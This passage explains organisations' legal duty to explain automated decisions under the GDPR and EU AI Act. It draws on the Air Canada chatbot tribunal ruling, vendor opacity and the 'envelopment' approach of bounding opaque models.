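The controller owes the explanation under the GDPR, and the deployer owes it under Article 86 of the EU AI Act. Neither can pass the duty to a machine. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It added that he had no reason to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the same site.

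The organisation has to answer for whether the explanation is true and, separately, whether the decision is justified. A bank's system could state the pass mark correctly even if the pass mark were unfair. Explaining the formula more thoroughly would not resolve a complaint about that unfairness.

The organisation may not know enough to answer. In the Kuro project, outside vendors had supplied some of the decision mechanisms, and the researchers found these "off limits" when they tried to document the model. A bank in this position would owe its customers an explanation that only its supplier could give. It should therefore secure the necessary information in the purchase contract. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to tell deployers how the systems work and what their limits are, but this duty has been postponed.

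Where nobody can fully explain a model, an organisation can still control what it does. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) studies an organisation that limited its opaque models by choosing their training data carefully, controlling their inputs and outputs, and setting clear boundaries on their tasks. The term "envelopment" comes from robotics, where factories mark out the area a robot's arm can reach and keep people out of it. Staff can explain the limits on a model, but a refused applicant wouldn't learn from them why the model gave a low score. For decisions the GDPR covers, the organisation would still have to explain the procedure or use a model it can explain.
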